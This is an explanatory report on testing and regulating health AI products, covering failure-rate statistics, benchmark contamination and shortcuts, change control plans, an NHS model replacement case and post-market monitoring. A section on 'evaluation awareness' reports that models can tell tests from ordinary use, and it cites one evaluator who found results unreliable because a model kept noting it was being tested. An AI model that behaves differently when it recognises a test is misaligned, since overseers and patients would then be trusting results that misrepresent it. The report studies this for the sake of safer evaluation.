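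This difference is the strongest argument for change, because developers benefit from describing their products vaguely and no regulator tests the products with the most users. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. Bean and colleagues want developers to test such systems with real users before release, and recommend that regulators use this testing as a foundation for judging them.

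Opponents of stricter rules can argue that some people have few alternatives to chatbots. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing" for people who struggle to afford or reach a doctor. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, discourages people from using chatbots to triage emergencies but recommends them for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards. If regulation led companies to block all medical questions, patients would lose these uses too.

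How much they would lose is uncertain. In the Oxford study, people without a chatbot chose the right next step about as often as people with one, so the loss might be small, at least with the models of 2024. However, Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which people who used an AI symptom checker became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. A purpose-built symptom checker is easier to test than a general chatbot, and its results may not carry over to one.

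Review would also be hard to carry out. Companies update general-purpose models often, and requiring a full application for each version could delay all updates, including safety fixes. Regulators would also need a test they could defend, which is difficult when one change of format can move the measured rate of missed emergencies from 17% to 50%.

A narrower rule could apply to a function instead of a whole chatbot. The FDA already reviews only the medical functions of products that also have non-medical ones. It could require evidence for a health feature that advises people how urgently to seek care, including a trial with members of the public and the rates at which the feature advises too much or too little urgency, while exempting explanations of test results or medical terms. This seems more workable than reviewing everything ChatGPT can do, and would require evidence where a wrong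 answer is most dangerous. But a user can ask about chest pain in the ordinary chat window as easily as in the health feature. If the rule covered only the health feature, a company could avoid it by removing the label and continuing to answer the same questions.

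## What testing can miss

ChatGPT may answer 40 million health questions a day. If a chatbot with that many users' questions to answer gave dangerous advice once in 100,000 replies, it would give 400 dangerous replies a day. A test of 1,000 questions would have a 99% chance of finding none of them.

### Rare failures

Suppose a symptom checker completes 1,000 test conversations without a dangerous reply. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. A product that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations would pass all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against that rate. The chance falls to 5% at a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. For any large number n of tests without a failure, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3/n. *Clean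 Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the idea to papers from 1934 and 1983.

A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still give 300 dangerous replies in 100,000 conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a maker would need 299,572 tests without a failure to show a rate below one in 100,000, the kind of figure at issue in a Texas case about advertised error rates. If two clinicians each spent three minutes on every transcript, they would need about 30,000 hours in total. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 474,000.

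Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, does not dismiss such tests. A modest benchmark can support a claim about common failures, because 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Kaur wants developers to publish the upper bound on the failure rate instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs.

The bound assumes that the grader catches every failure, the test cases come from the same mix as real conversations, and the tests are independent. A grader that misses 10% of failures raises the bound only from 300 to about 330 in 100,000. A mismatch with real conversations can cause a much larger error, because finding no failures in one kind of case sets no limit on failures in another. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one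 another as to the real messages. These were general safety tests, but medical cases written by clinicians could differ from patients' messages in the same way.

Tests are not independent when their writers save time by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one ten times. A program that handles one wording will probably handle the others. If it always passed or failed all ten together, the maker would effectively have only 100 tests, and a run with no failures would still allow for up to 3,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. With a weak correlation of 0.1 between wordings, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1.9 (1 + 9 × 0.1). That leaves about 526 tests and an upper bound of roughly 570 failures in 100,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that published confidence intervals for some reading tests are probably too narrow for this reason.

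### Testing where the danger is

A maker can learn more from 1,000 tests by concentrating them on dangerous cases. If 2% of users have an emergency, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 20 emergencies. A program that passes all 20 could still miss up to 14% of emergencies in use. If all 1,000 tests are emergencies and the program passes every one, that upper limit falls to 0.3%. This means at most 6 missed emergencies in 100,000 conversations, instead of 300 with the random sample. Passing about 6,000 emergency tests without a failure would lower the limit to one missed emergency in 100,000 conversations.

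This saving depends on knowing how often emergencies occur and testing a realistic mix of them. It also doesn't help with other dangers, such as a wrong dose for someone with a cold.

Unweighted test sets may contain very few dangerous cases. One in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) has only 2 high-risk cases among 60, so a system could fail both and still score 97%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that dangerous errors across 34 models clustered in a small set of questions, and each of the 15 worst questions produced a high-risk error in more than half of the models. A maker could build tests around questions that earlier models failed, though these might miss a weakness that only a new model has.

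Testers may need to ask even a well-chosen question many times to see a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a banking scam. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when each was made once, and at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when each was made 10,000 times.

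To avoid so many tries, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make harmful replies common. They then corrected the count for how much less likely the original model was to write each reply. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a foundation model usually lacks.

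### Remembered questions

Most medical benchmarks are public, so their questions may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A model can then reproduce answers it has seen without being able to work out answers to new questions. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that after further training on medical benchmarks, models could regenerate 14% to 21% of the answer options that researchers had removed. A developer can also tune a model to one test at the expense of its performance elsewhere, a risk that *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes.

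In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tried to measure how much models' scores depend on memory. They showed twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 exam-style questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed about a quarter. But depending on the model, 56% to 71% of all the questions were ones it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher on the questions that a model could reconstruct.

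Contamination therefore probably inflates these scores but does not explain most of them. The method is indirect, because a model may infer a question it has not seen from distinctive answer options, or may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

Public benchmarks can also contain mistakes. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes an audit that corrected more than twenty errors in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation. Where an error made the answer key wrong, a model could have scored the point only by giving the same wrong answer. Fresh questions reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that testers can regenerate, though someone still has to check each new answer key.

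### Shortcuts and wording

A model can also reach the right answer through a clue that would not help in a clinic. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, where guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3% without the images because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the right response when an image is missing, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

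Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. Accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points for most models. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, so shortcuts may not explain the whole fall.

Two other studies changed the answer options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 68 questions, and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options and had a separate model grade the free-text answers. Scores fell most for MedGemma 4B and 27B, two models that Google specialised for medicine. Patients do not give a symptom checker four possible answers, so the lower scores better reflect the task it has to do.

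Neither study gave the altered questions to doctors, who might also have found them harder. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* does compare models with physicians. The o1, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models did worse than physicians on questions designed so that a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer, and they were overconfident.

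The wording of a case can change a model's accuracy even when the medical facts stay the same. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), GPT-4o chose the right level of care slightly more often than clinicians, 91.7% against 90.5%, but its accuracy dropped when the researchers rewrote the patients' accounts in more colourful language. MedGemma 27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but was among the models least affected by the rewording, so a buyer comparing only the original scores would have missed its main advantage.

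| Study | What the researchers changed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" | DeepSeek-R1 9, o3-mini 16, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26, Gemini 2.0 Flash 34, GPT-4o 37, Llama 3.3 70B 38 |
| Gu and colleagues | Swapped the image so that another option became right | GPT-5 32, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33, o4-mini 34, GPT-4o almost none |
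| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Hid the answer options | Average of twelve models 31, range 24 to 40 |
| *Sense and Sensitivity* | Made the patient's language more colourful | GPT-4o 10, Qwen2.5-32B 16, MedGemma 27B at most 4 |

Models also differ in which kinds of pressure affect them most. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that emotional wording cut GPT-5's score on the study's own index by 39%, while DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro were more vulnerable to a different kind of pressure. But these three models and Qwen3-Max changed their judgement of urgency in only about 5% of cases.

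*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) used an automated tester that kept altering exam questions in response to each model's replies. The typical model eventually gave wrong answers to more than nine in ten of the questions it had first answered correctly. This measures how well models withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail, so it is weak evidence of how often they fail ordinary patients.

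### When a model recognises a test

A good test result could also mislead if a model behaves differently when tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness", which need not involve consciousness or any wish to deceive. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists cues identified in earlier work, including testing vocabulary and unusually formal exchanges, both of which may appear in a clinician's neatly written test case.

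*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In each, a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also cites reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on evaluation awareness in their own models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

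No published study appears to have measured this effect in a health product. The general findings make it plausible, but a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use and still give the same medical advice in both. A difference could also have an innocent cause. For instance, a model trained on thousands of exam questions may give more thorough answers to messages that resemble them.

To measure how much a symptom checker's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, a tester could send it identical patient messages and vary only the surrounding cues, such as an instruction that mentions an evaluation. If the messages changed too, the tester could not tell whether the system was responding to the cues or to the wording. If the effect exists, running more tests of the same kind will not remove it, because they all share the same cues. Shadow deployment offers some protection because its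 inputs come from real patients.

### Evidence beyond test results

Limits built into a product can cover inputs that nobody tested. A cap on dose changes, like UpDoc's default of 20%, applies to every conversation, and an engineer can inspect the code that enforces it. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (2025) describes a chatbot that uses verified calculators for its arithmetic. It gave no wrong results in one simulated conversation with a clinician, but it occasionally gave them when the clinician used medical shorthand, because the language model had entered the wrong values.

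Limits built into a system, such as a maximum dose, are the best protection against rare and severe errors that its maker can define in advance. The maker cannot write a simple rule against some other errors, such as false reassurance.

Examining a model's internal workings may reveal differences that its replies do not, as the work on evaluation awareness shows. But a classifier with an AUROC of 0.7 makes too many mistakes to certify a product, and many makers cannot inspect the foundation model they use. The FDA's proposed voluntary file on foundation models would help a little. According to Innolitics, it could cover known failures in healthcare and the origin of the training data, which is relevant to contamination. However, the FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

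Outside testers can sometimes get more evidence from fewer attempts because they adapt to what they find. Kaur imagines a team that would expose an unsafe model 90% of the time and wrongly flag an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team finds nothing, that result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 failure-free tests from a fixed set, when the question is whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The team has to measure its own success rates first, partly by trying its methods on a model known to be unsafe. A method that defeats nearly every model, like the one Pan and colleagues used, cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

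Live use soon produces more conversations than any test. A product with 100,000 conversations a week reaches 300,000 in three weeks, but nobody grades most of them. If a chatbot advises a man having a heart attack to stay at home and he dies, his family may never connect his death with the advice. Incident reports can prove that a rare failure happens, but an absence of reports is not equivalent to a series of tests without failures. Covington notes that the FDA is still asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for robust monitoring afterwards.

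### The comparison with drugs and doctors

Regulators also approve drugs on incomplete evidence. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. Clinicians start work without having faced every situation, as the FDA recognises in its comparison with medical exams. Requiring makers of health software to rule out every rare failure before approval would therefore set a standard that no drug or doctor meets.

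The history of drug regulation also shows how to handle the uncertainty. Kaur points out that after disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, regulators came to require trials large enough to support their claims, with plans fixed in advance, rather than dismissing trials as useless.

Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, but researchers quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* point out that FDA clearance of a device does not necessarily require better clinical outcomes. A tablet also keeps the same composition after approval, whereas a supplier may replace the foundation model inside a chatbot.

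One doctor's blind spot mainly affects that doctor's patients, whereas every copy of a program has the same blind spots, and different programs may share them too. In the study of 34 clinical models, all of them got one question wrong, and 33 gave an answer that the researchers classed as high-risk. A patient who asked another chatbot for a second opinion would probably have received the same dangerous advice.

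The comparison with drugs and new doctors supports letting a product into use before anyone knows its rarest failures, but only with similar safeguards. For a symptom checker, that would mean a limited launch, with clinicians reviewing a sample of its conversations and the maker following up on what happened to the patients.

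## Updates and monitoring after approval

A test result describes the version the tester ran. If a company later rewrites its symptom checker's instructions, or a supplier replaces the language model underneath, someone has to decide whether the old result still counts. Under device law, the answer has usually depended on whether the change is "significant". In the United States, a maker with a 510(k) clearance has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the EU and Great Britain, the maker of a higher-risk device has to submit a significant change to its notified or approved body.

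These rules suit a product that changes every few years. A maker that wants to adjust its software every month must either apply constantly or save up its improvements, including fixes for known faults.

### How a change plan works

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker get permission for future changes when it gets permission for the product. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans in December 2022. For software that looks for bleeds on brain scans, the process would run like this:

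1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests that the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application and authorises it along with the device.
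5. When the new scanner arrives, the maker retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new application. If it fails, the plan gives the maker no permission to release it.

A plan cannot change what the product is for, so the bleed detector could not become a tumour detector this way.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the maker planned in advance and documented for the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. For medical devices, this provision takes effect with the other high-risk duties in August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent.

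Great Britain has guidance on change plans, but no legislation supports it yet. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) lists the three parts of a British plan: the scope of the changes, the method for making them safely and an assessment of their impact. Draft regulations would give these plans legal force. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* explains that makers could make the changes in an approved plan without repeated assessments, provided they have robust quality and risk management and data from live use. According to DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, the government proposed to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and expects them to take effect in June 2027.

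The MHRA notes that the draft covers only products that an approved body oversees. The maker of a Class I ambient scribe therefore could not get a plan approved, and would still decide for itself which updates are significant.

Small changes can also add up. If a plan lets each update lower sensitivity by one percentage point, ten updates could reduce it from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. A maker can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the regulator first approved. Experts quoted in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which covers a February 2026 session on change plans, strongly agreed that makers should track cumulative change. They could not say at what point a series of small changes produces a new product.

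### Replacing the model in an NHS summariser

NHS England used the MHRA's sandbox to test whether a plan could cover replacing an entire language model. Its tool, Safe Summarisation, drafts summaries of hospital stays. A language model copies relevant quotations from the patient's notes, then turns them into a four-section summary. A clinician accepts each section, edits it or has it rewritten. The MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* includes NHS England's account of moving the tool from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6, both made by Anthropic.

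The team began by comparing the two models' designs and rated most of the differences as minor. Three called for extra care:

- The newer model's depth of reasoning was adjustable, so the team would fix the setting.
- The newer model was likely to give more even weight to everything in a long text, so the team would test it on long lists of quotations.
- The newer model refused fewer requests, so clinicians would check any passages about overdoses or self-harm that the old one had declined to copy.

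The team then ran the new version on two weeks of synthetic notes and had an LLM judge score the summaries. To pass, the new version had to meet five conditions:

- No measure was significantly worse.
- Completeness and groundedness (whether the notes support the summary) were significantly better.
- Users' feedback was no worse.
- A brief clinical review found no safety concerns.
- The device's assessed risk did not rise.

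Completeness and conciseness improved, readability fell, and the other measures did not change significantly. The new version therefore failed the first condition and met only half of the second. NHS England found that the newer model's summaries were denser with information, which probably explains the lower readability. NHS England concluded that a plan might cover some model replacements if it had clear thresholds, monitoring and controls. However, this replacement should not have gone ahead without further work, according to the team's criteria.

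The conditions also needed work. When the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times, groundedness stayed at its maximum of 1.0. A new version could not improve on an old one that already scored 1.0. Completeness varied widely between runs, and the team had not calibrated the judge.

NHS England therefore measured completeness another way. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scores how similar the two answers are. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the score is zero. This is a better test for omissions because clinicians choose the facts that matter, although two answers that give different doses may still score as similar.

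Most experts at the MHRA workshop thought that switching to a different version of a foundation model would usually fall outside a plan, while small changes to instructions could fall inside one. But completeness rose significantly when NHS England made one such small change, adding a few sentences that told the model it was a senior consultant. The MHRA concluded that the type of technical change cannot by itself determine whether a change is significant.

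The strongest argument for letting a plan cover a replacement model is that the maker may have to switch when a supplier retires the old one. But the plan would need tougher tests than NHS England's. That exercise used only synthetic notes, and no clinicians worked with the summaries under time pressure, so it shows that a team can follow such a plan but not that the plan protects patients.

A plan normally includes a way to return to the previous version, but this is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Going back to summaries written by hand may also be unrealistic once a hospital has reorganised its staff around the software.

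NHS England intends to certify Safe Summarisation as a Class I device, so under the draft regulations the tool could not have an approved plan. Two London hospital trusts already use a related Class I tool from NHS England for discharge letters, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026).

### Statistical and clinical significance

NHS England compared the two versions' scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the share of old and new summaries at or below each possible score and takes the largest gap between the two shares. At the usual 5% level, a gap of about 19 percentage points is significant with 100 summaries from each version, but 2 points is enough with 10,000 from each. With enough summaries, the test can therefore flag a difference in readability that no clinician would notice.

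A statistical test comparing two versions of an AI system can also miss a difference that could kill a patient. Suppose the new version omits a drug allergy from one summary in 200. This would widen the gap in completeness scores by at most half a percentage point, which the test would probably not detect even with 10,000 summaries. The MHRA found in all three areas of its sandbox that statistical significance and clinical importance differ, and it recommends that manufacturers justify their thresholds on both statistical and clinical grounds.

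Eye2Gene, another product in the sandbox, shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. The software reads retinal scans. One model predicts whether a patient has an inherited eye disease, with 93% accuracy on an independent test set, and another ranks the 63 genes that might be responsible. The company's draft plan would have allowed updates as long as the first model's accuracy stayed between 70% and 98%. The upper limit was a check for overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its data that do not help with new patients. The lower limit would have let errors rise from 7 in 100 patients to 30 in 100. Workshop participants thought the plan needed much more detail, especially about how the company would make decisions.

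Inherited eye diseases are rare, so a clinic may also be unable to tell whether the software has crossed such a limit. If a clinic learns the true diagnosis of 20 patients in a year and the software was right about 17 of them, its real accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 95%, a range that includes both the original 93% and values below the 70% floor. The gene predictions often can't be checked, because genetic tests are inconclusive in more than 40% of cases. Meanwhile, a new scanner might change the statistical properties of every image without affecting any diagnosis.

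The participants also discussed making later updates easier by including all of the roughly 300 known genes in Eye2Gene's intended purpose but labelling the product for only 63, so that each new gene would count as a planned change. They objected to broad claims without supporting data and agreed that the label should list only what the company had validated. They also doubted that clinicians would accept updates made without their knowledge. They preferred a log that clinicians could consult at any time, with alerts only for clinically relevant changes.

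A plan could also set thresholds for particular groups of patients. The maker of DeepX AI, the skin cancer tool, explored whether poor results on darker skin could trigger retraining under a plan. Participants supported this in principle, within fixed limits. But British images of darker skin are scarce, and nobody knew whether regulators would accept foreign or synthetic ones. The maker would also have to show that the retrained model did not perform worse for other patients.

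### Changes made by the foundation model's developer

NHS England chose when to change models, but other makers may have their model changed by a supplier. Hall Render lists the features that a foundation model's developer can control, including what the model refuses to discuss, its content policies, the format of its replies and version management. The maker of the health product may have little access to information about these features. If an update made a model more willing to discuss overdoses, a hospital summariser might produce more complete summaries, but a wellness chatbot might start giving dangerous answers.

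The FDA's suggested remedy is the voluntary, confidential file on foundation models mentioned earlier. It would use the agency's "master file" system, through which suppliers can already share trade secrets with the FDA. Reviewers could then read about a model without its developer having to reveal its trade secrets to device makers. Innolitics reports that the file could include the developer's commitments about updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that lodging a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

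The commitments about updates could be the most useful part of the developer's file. If a developer promised to give 90 days' notice of a change and to keep the old version running in the meantime, every maker would have time to rerun its tests. But a developer whose main customers are not in healthcare has little reason to agree to this. The file would also become outdated unless the developer revised it with each release. Makers can get some of the same protection by contract, if a supplier agrees to provide a fixed version for a set period.

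### Monitoring a product in use

The FDA's discussion paper suggests monitoring a generative product after sale through repeated benchmarks, clinicians' review of samples, and drift detection. Incident reports, which device law already requires, are a fourth method. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* records that the British company Newton's Tree took FAMOS, a service meant to monitor AI products in real time, through the agency's 2024–25 pilot. The following example uses invented numbers to show what such a service could and could not detect.

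Suppose monitoring covers a bleed detector at a hospital that scans 400 heads a week. About 8 of the scans show a bleed. The detector flags 40 scans, including 7 of the 8 bleeds.

**Repeated benchmarks.** The maker reruns the detector on the same 1,000 stored scans every month. This would reveal a faulty software update, but not that the hospital's new scanner produces images the detector cannot read. The stored scans came from older machines, and a locked model always gives the same answers to them. For a chatbot, a monthly rerun could expose a change that the model's supplier had not announced, but up to a month after it happened.

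Clinicians who review a random sample of 50 scans a week will see about one bleed. If the detector started to miss half of all bleeds, they would find a missed one about every two weeks and might need a couple of months to be confident that something had changed. Comparing the detector's output with the radiologist's report on every scan would be faster, but it would not reveal a bleed that the radiologist also missed because they trusted the software.

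A drift alarm tracks a figure, such as the number of scans flagged each week, and sounds when it leaves its usual range. Suppose a detector that looks for bleeds flags about 40 scans a week. With only chance variation, the count will nearly always fall between 22 and 58. If a new scanner pushed it to 70, the alarm would sound within a week. If the detector started to miss half of the bleeds, the count would fall only to about 37, and the alarm would not sound. The alarm might also sound when nothing is wrong, for example if the hospital opened a trauma unit and began to see more bleeds.

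NHS England found that drift in language models can be even harder to detect. Halfway through four weeks of synthetic notes, its team introduced an invented disease that could not have been in the model's training data. The monitoring measures did not change. The model could infer what it needed from the surrounding symptoms, which is reassuring, but the LLM judge had no information about the disease either, so it could not have detected a mistake about it. Completeness scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other clues from the notes. The team concluded that monitoring for unusual inputs, combined with rapid user feedback, would work better than relying on the judge.

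American device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. In Britain, clinicians and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. These reports can reveal rare failures, but only if someone realises that the software was involved and reports it. A radiologist who spots a bleed that the software missed will usually correct the radiology report without filing an incident report. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a rise from two to six might mean that the product has become worse or that three times as many hospitals now use it.

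The MHRA accepts that current monitoring rules assume changes in performance are distinct and noticeable, whereas an AI system may change gradually without anyone noticing. Participants in the Eye2Gene workshop wanted a button in the software for marking an output as right or wrong, with a link to the Yellow Card scheme. At the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, according to RAPS, committee members suggested periodic review of chat transcripts, error reports to the manufacturer and a central database of errors.

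The Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2026) wants monitoring to be transparent to people other than the manufacturer. The FDA's ideas would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, though MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and insurers could also have a role. If a manufacturer does all the monitoring itself, it decides how thoroughly to look for faults that would reduce its sales.

### Less evidence before approval, more afterwards

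The main policy dispute is whether products with better monitoring should get easier entry to the market. The FDA asks in its discussion paper whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for continuous monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, had already asked for this at an FDA advisory meeting.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot, which lets makers such as Limbic sell certain devices before authorisation, is already a limited version of the exchange. It is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment scheme that covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. ACCESS pays providers partly according to patients' results, which gives everyone involved a reason to record outcomes. But without a comparison group, those outcomes can make a product look more effective than it is. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved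 too, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed that improvement to whatever they were using.

In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Of the 761 responses to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Under the proposed staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates, a new model could receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use under supervision. HTN reports that makers would start with healthcare providers that are ready to use AI safely, and that the Commission also wants more regular reports on how products perform. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes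 expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists two further recommendations, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients.

When the government published the report, it promised a response but did not commit itself to any of the proposals.

In January 2026 Utah went further, on a narrower task, by announcing a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed. Controlled drugs are excluded. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they take effect, after which the system can issue renewals in that class by itself. Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but renewing a prescription is a different task, which mainly requires noticing what has changed since a doctor chose the drug.

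Reviewing 250 cases will expose common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if reviewers found no errors, the true error rate could be 1.2%. Physicians who review the same record as the AI may also miss mistakes because the record lacks an important fact, such as a decline in the patient's kidney function since the last blood test. Utah's threshold is a sensible point to reduce supervision, provided that some checking continues.

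The best argument for moving evidence collection to after launch is that earlier tests cover only one version of the product, often with simulated patients, and both the product and its users will change. Delaying launch also harms people whom a good product would have helped, especially those with no other care.

The first objection to replacing testing before sale with monitoring afterwards is that patients who use a product in its first months bear the uncertainty that testing would have reduced, and they may not know it. The American Hospital Association, which generally favours flexible rules, says that gaps remain in the monitoring of devices after deployment, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. If monitoring is already weak, it is a poor substitute for evidence gathered before sale.

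Regulators can also be slow to withdraw a product that turns out not to work. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that the maker confirm its benefit. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A company can switch off software in minutes, but a hospital that has reorganised its work around the software will resist losing it. The experts who discussed returning to handwritten summaries recognised this.

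The exchange is therefore easiest to defend when failures are common enough to notice quickly and mild enough to correct. That is true of a scribe that misspells drug names, but not of a symptom checker that occasionally reassures someone having a heart attack. For riskier products, the regulator could require the maker to start small and to agree in advance which results would stop the launch.

Suppose a symptom checker gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. If it launches nationally and handles 100,000 conversations a week, clinicians who review a random 200 of them each week have an 18% chance of seeing dangerous advice in any given week. On average, they would first find it after five or six weeks, when the product would already have given dangerous advice in about 550 conversations. If the maker instead started with 1,000 conversations a week and clinicians read all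 of them promptly, they would find the first case after about a week, and it would probably be the only one so far. Reading every conversation would take 50 hours of clinicians' time a week, at three minutes each.

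## Assurance by hospitals and private certifiers

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance under which an ambient scribe can stay outside device law if its maker intends it only to transcribe and summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to check. NHS England had taken a stricter view in April 2025. A hospital that buys a scribe outside device law therefore has to judge it. NHS England and the MHRA reminded hospital chiefs in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that they remain responsible for using these products safely.

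### The NHS clinical safety standards

England has two safety standards for health software, and both apply whether or not the software is a medical device. Makers follow DCB0129, while the hospitals, surgeries and social care providers that use the software follow DCB0160. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Under each standard, an organisation has to produce or appoint the following:

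- **A hazard log** lists the ways the product could harm a patient, with the causes, the controls and the remaining risk for each.
- **A safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.
- **A clinical safety officer** is a named clinician, trained in digital safety, who oversees this work.

A maker can give every customer the same safety case, but each hospital also has to write its own, because the risks depend partly on how the hospital sets up and uses the product.

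The standards have less legal force than their wording suggests. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since made compliance with such standards compulsory and extended the duty to suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only for future versions. Its consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026. Makers, providers and safety officers in its focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and said that they lack rules for AI and are too weakly enforced.

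### One hazard, from cause to remaining risk

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, but the AI scribe leaves this out of the note and the doctor signs it. Months later, another doctor reads the note and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction.

The hazard log would list several causes. The microphone may not pick up the words, or an interpreter may fail to pass them on. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters in simulated consultations left out nine pieces of information. One scribe repeated six of these omissions in its notes, and another repeated seven. The language model may also lose an allergy that the microphone picked up. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known", which is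 worse than a blank because the next doctor has no reason to ask.

The maker can reduce the risk with a fixed allergy field that reads "not discussed" unless someone mentions allergies. The hospital can stop the scribe from changing the allergy list in the patient's record, use prescribing software that warns about listed allergies, and train doctors to check the scribe's allergy field.

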